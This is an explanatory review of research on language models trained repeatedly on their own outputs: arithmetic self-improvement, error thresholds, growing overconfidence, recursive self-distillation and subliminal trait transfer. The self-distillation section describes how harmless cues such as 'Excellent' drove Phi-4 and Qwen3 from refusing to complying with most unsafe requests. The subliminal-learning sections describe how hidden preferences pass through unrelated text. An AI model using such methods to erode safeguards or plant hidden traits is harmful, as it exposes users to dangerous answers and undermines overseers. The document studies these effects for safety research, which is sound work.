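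The model first learned from 2 million correct sums of numbers with up to 16 digits. In each later round, it answered 50,000 problems that were one digit longer than before, and the researchers trained it on these unchecked answers together with its earlier data. This training eventually enabled it to add 100-digit numbers almost perfectly.

Some of those answers were wrong. After each further round, the researchers retested the model on the 19-digit problems it had answered incorrectly in its own training data. Its accuracy on these problems fell, as the simple view predicts, but it kept learning to solve longer problems. It seems to have memorised the wrong answers as exceptions without learning a wrong method of addition. In terms of belief depth, the errors became more persistent but did not generalise.

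### How much error the model tolerates

To find out when errors do spread, Lee and colleagues planted some in the training data. One kind replaced the whole answer with a random number of the same length. The other kinds imitated the model's own mistakes by changing some of the last three digits by one, deleting up to three of them, or both. The researchers planted the errors after round 5 or round 20 and continued for five more rounds.

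The model's accuracy held up until errors in its training data passed a threshold, then collapsed. The threshold was higher after round 20 than after round 5, and random numbers did less harm than imitations of the model's own mistakes. In a separate test, the model still performed well when up to 80% of the 19-digit answers were random. (The researchers describe this as corrupting 80% of the training data, but they left the data for shorter sums unchanged.) The model's actual answers did more harm than answers with random errors and similar overall accuracy, probably because its mistakes follow a pattern that it can learn.

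On harder tasks, such as addition written the usual way, errors built up from round to round until training failed. Discarding unusually short answers prevented this, and accuracy stayed above 98% for numbers of up to 70 digits. For multiplication, the researchers trained five models separately and kept only answers on which at least four agreed. On problems with five- and six-digit numbers, this raised the share of correct answers from 31% to 93.3%. Neither filter requires knowing the right answer.

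Unfiltered training can also make a model lose most of an ability it already has. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a code-writing model's score on one benchmark fell from 45% to 29% after one round of training on its own programs, and to 5% after five rounds.

### Why repetition alone need not strengthen an answer

Training on a model's own answers does not automatically make those answers more probable. Suppose a model answers a question with "A" 90% of the time and "B" 10% of the time. Training on a sampled answer raises that answer's score in proportion to the probability the model had given to the alternative. Each "A" therefore pushes the score of "A" up by 0.1, and each "B" pushes it down by 0.9. On average, the change is

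0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The same holds for any number of possible answers *y*, because their probabilities always add up to 1:

E[∇ ln *p*(*y*)] = Σ *p*(*y*) · ∇*p*(*y*)/*p*(*y*) = ∇ Σ *p*(*y*) = ∇1 = 0

Here ∇ stands for the direction in which training changes the weights.

In practice, models do become more confident. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) describes a model that answered the same 3,000 questions in every round and trained on its answers. Its accuracy hardly changed, but it became steadily more overconfident. Most of the increase came from training on each answer twice. The rest came from a common sampling method that leaves out unlikely words, so the rare answers that would have offset the increase never appeared. When the researchers sampled without leaving out any words and trained on each answer only once, the model's entropy on its own outputs stayed flat for five rounds.

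Most of this growth in confidence was general rather than specific to any claim, and rescaling all of the model's scores by a single factor, called the temperature, can correct it. If repetition had strengthened particular beliefs, some claims would have gained much more confidence than others. There was one sign of a more specific change: the answers the model was most sure of became less reliable.

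### From refusal to compliance

The clearest counterexample to the simple view uses self-distillation, in which developers train a model to make the same predictions without a hint that it makes with one. In the recursive version, the updated model supplies the predictions for the next round. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (Abdel Sadek, Di Gennaro and Yang, 2026) applied the recursive version to two open models, Microsoft's Phi-4 14B and Alibaba's Qwen3 14B. The training set was 20 harmful requests, which both models initially refused or answered safely. The hint was a harmless cue, such as the word "Excellent".

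In on-policy training, the model first answers without the cue. The software then adds the cue after the answer and has the model compute new probabilities for each word of that answer. Training minimises

*L*(θ) = E[ Σₜ KL( π(· | *x*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁) ‖ sg[π(· | *x*, *f*, *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁)] ) ]

The terms have the following meanings:

- *x* is the request, *f* is the cue, and *y*₁…*y*ₜ₋₁ is the answer up to the current token.
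- π(· | …) is the set of probabilities that the model, with weights θ, gives to all possible next tokens. The first set comes from the model without the cue (the student) and the second from the same model with the cue (the teacher).
- KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P* ln(*P*/*Q*) measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. It is zero when they are the same.
- sg, short for "stop-gradient", holds the teacher's probabilities fixed, so training moves the student towards the teacher and not the other way round.
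- Σₜ adds up the differences over the whole answer, and E averages over the answers that the student writes.

For example, suppose that an answer can begin with only two words, "Sorry", which leads to a refusal, or "Well", which leads to a cautious explanation. Without the cue, the model gives them probabilities of 0.90 and 0.10. With the cue, it gives them 0.85 and 0.15. The loss for this word is

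0.90 ln(0.90/0.85) + 0.10 ln(0.10/0.15) ≈ 0.011

and it falls to zero once the student also gives "Well" a probability of 0.15. The text the model trained on may have begun with "Sorry", but training still made "Well" more likely.

The updated model is now the teacher. If the cue again multiplies the odds of "Well" by the same factor, about 1.6, the next round raises its probability to 0.22. After five rounds it is 0.53. With the original model as a permanent teacher, it would stay at 0.15. (The numbers are invented, and real training takes many small steps instead of matching the teacher completely in each round.)

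The off-policy version puts the cue before the answer, trains on the answers the model then writes, and swaps the two distributions in the KL term. With "Excellent" as the cue, off-policy training raised compliance on SORRY-Bench, a set of 440 unsafe requests, from 26% to 94% for Phi-4 after only 80 updates and from 31% to 97% for Qwen3 after only 120. On-policy training raised compliance to between 47% and 57%. The trained models gave detailed answers to dangerous requests but did as well as before on mathematics and instruction-following tests.

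These figures are close to the worst case, because the researchers reported results from the point in training when the models did worst on a separate set of unsafe requests. They left out versions that produced too much gibberish, as the models eventually did after very long training.

### Which parts of the procedure matter

The increase was not due to the cue asking for compliance, since the original models were no more compliant with "Excellent" or "I like Owls" in the prompt than without them. But during training, "I like Owls" also raised compliance, to as much as 89% for Phi-4, while the control cue "Do not help with my request" left it about the same or lowered it. Messages from a simulated user instructed to accept refusals also raised compliance in Qwen3. It rose to as much as 55% in on-policy training, where the user praised each answer, and to as much as 64% in off-policy training,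 where the user only said beforehand how explanations should be presented.

When Abdel Sadek and colleagues instead fine-tuned the models directly on the first 20 safe answers, compliance fell slightly, as the simple view predicts. Compliance also did not rise in off-policy training when the original model remained the teacher throughout. The increase therefore depended on the teacher changing with the student. In later rounds, the model's own answers were becoming more compliant, so it was no longer training only on refusals. The simple view could explain part of this later growth, but not how the change began.

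The table shows compliance on SORRY-Bench after training with "Excellent" on different mixtures of requests.

| Training requests | Qwen3, off-policy | Qwen3, on-policy | Phi-4, off-policy | Phi-4, on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 31% | 31% | 26% | 26% |
| 15 harmful, 5 harmless | 88% | 49% | 99% | 79% |
| 10 harmful, 10 harmless | 84% | 48% | 94% | 98% |
| 5 harmful, 15 harmless | 72% | 14% | 90% | 75% |
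| Only selected harmless requests | 83% | 53% | 70% | 70% |

The researchers write that mixtures had a smaller effect than harmful requests alone, but for Phi-4 this is mostly untrue.

For the last row of the table, the researchers selected harmless requests by calculating which ones would push the model towards the answers of an already misaligned model. Randomly chosen harmless requests did not make the models misaligned on their own, so this is less likely to happen by accident than the table suggests. The result does show that a harmless request and a safe answer don't guarantee a safe update.

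Larger models changed more. Off-policy training with "Excellent" made the smallest Qwen3 model (0.6B parameters) less compliant, but it raised the 32B model's compliance by 64 percentage points. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that larger models respond more strongly to the cue, so training has a larger shift to amplify. They also found that the trained model differed from the original mainly in the first few words of its answers, which fits earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects how an answer begins. They regard their explanation as a hypothesis.

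### Traits that the text does not mention

Training can also pass on something that isn't stated in the text, an effect called subliminal learning. Alex Cloud and colleagues discovered it in 2025. They told a model that it loved owls and had it write sequences of numbers, then trained a second copy of the model on those numbers. After this training, the copy chose owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often.

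Even text that contradicts a trait can pass it on. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026), in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That*, told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved dolphins and had it paraphrase sentences such as "Dolphins are vicious bullies". Another copy of the model, trained on these paraphrases, chose dolphins 18.1 points more often than a copy trained on paraphrases written without the instruction. Paraphrases of sentences unrelated to animals had almost the same effect (19.1 points). The effect was smaller for eagles and weak or absent for three other animals.

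In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose an explanation for how a model's preference can pass to a copy trained on numbers the model wrote. An instruction to love owls shifts the model's activations in a particular direction, which makes owls a more likely answer and also slightly changes which numbers the model writes. A copy of the model can match those numbers by learning the same shift, and it then favours owls too. When the researchers removed the direction from the first model while it wrote the numbers, the copy hardly picked up the preference. Adding the copy's learned direction to a model that had not been trained on the numbers reproduced much of the preference.

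Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of a small set of added ones. It also depended on the prompt. One model named wolves in 50% of its answers with the system prompt from training and in 13% without it, compared with 9% before training. But Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found the effect in a small model after training all its weights, and a much weaker effect between models with different starting weights.

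Tang and colleagues' other experiment is closer to repeated self-training, because the student wrote the text. It continued passages of ordinary web text, and the researchers removed any that mentioned the target animal. A teacher that preferred the animal then supplied probabilities for each next word, and the student learned the preference from these. Some of the signal was quite direct, since the teacher gave animal names higher probabilities even where the student hadn't written them. Excluding those names from the loss greatly reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it when both models started from the same weights.

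In these experiments, the teacher had the trait from the start. In Abdel Sadek and colleagues' experiment, the cue did not make the original model more compliant, so there was no harmful trait to pass on at first. In both cases, training on a text can teach a model the conditions under which the text was written, as well as what the text says.

### A changed disposition or a changed belief

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way, and a model can have one without any related belief. For example, a model may tend to name owls as its favourite animal without holding any particular belief about owls.

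Subliminal learning may pass on even less than a preference. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) trained models on numbers from a teacher that hated cats. These models named a cat as an animal they loved in 39% of answers, about as often as models whose teacher loved cats (42%) and far more often than the original model (8%). They had picked up the topic but not the teacher's attitude to it. The attitude did matter for the colour crimson, which models named as their favourite 65% of the time when their teacher loved it and 3% of the time when their teacher hated it.

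An experiment in *Beyond Owls* (2026) comes closer to passing on knowledge. The teacher had learned to predict the outputs of a small random network, and the student trained only on the teacher's word continuations and answers to ordinary instructions. The student's predictions then explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher and 27% for a simple linear formula. The method worked well only when the student trained on the teacher's probabilities for many possible words, not just the words the teacher produced.

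None of these studies of repeated self-training or subliminal learning measured operative belief. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy, and Abdel Sadek and colleagues measured compliance. A model may give dangerous instructions while still representing them as dangerous, and asking it to screen other people's requests for harm would help show whether it does. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* comes closest because it measured confidence in factual answers, but confidence in an answer doesn't show whether the model uses that answer elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues did test belief after training, but the training documents were written by other models. Sturgeon and colleagues tested belief after character training, which used a teacher's answers as well as the model's self-descriptions.

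Truth probes would be especially hard to interpret after repeated self-training, because they may track how likely a statement is as text, and self-training often makes a model's own statements more likely. A probe could give a higher reading for "aluminium melts at 460 °C" just because the model had trained on that sentence many times. The furnace temperature the model chooses is a better test, because training on the sentence should change it only if the model relies on what the sentence says.
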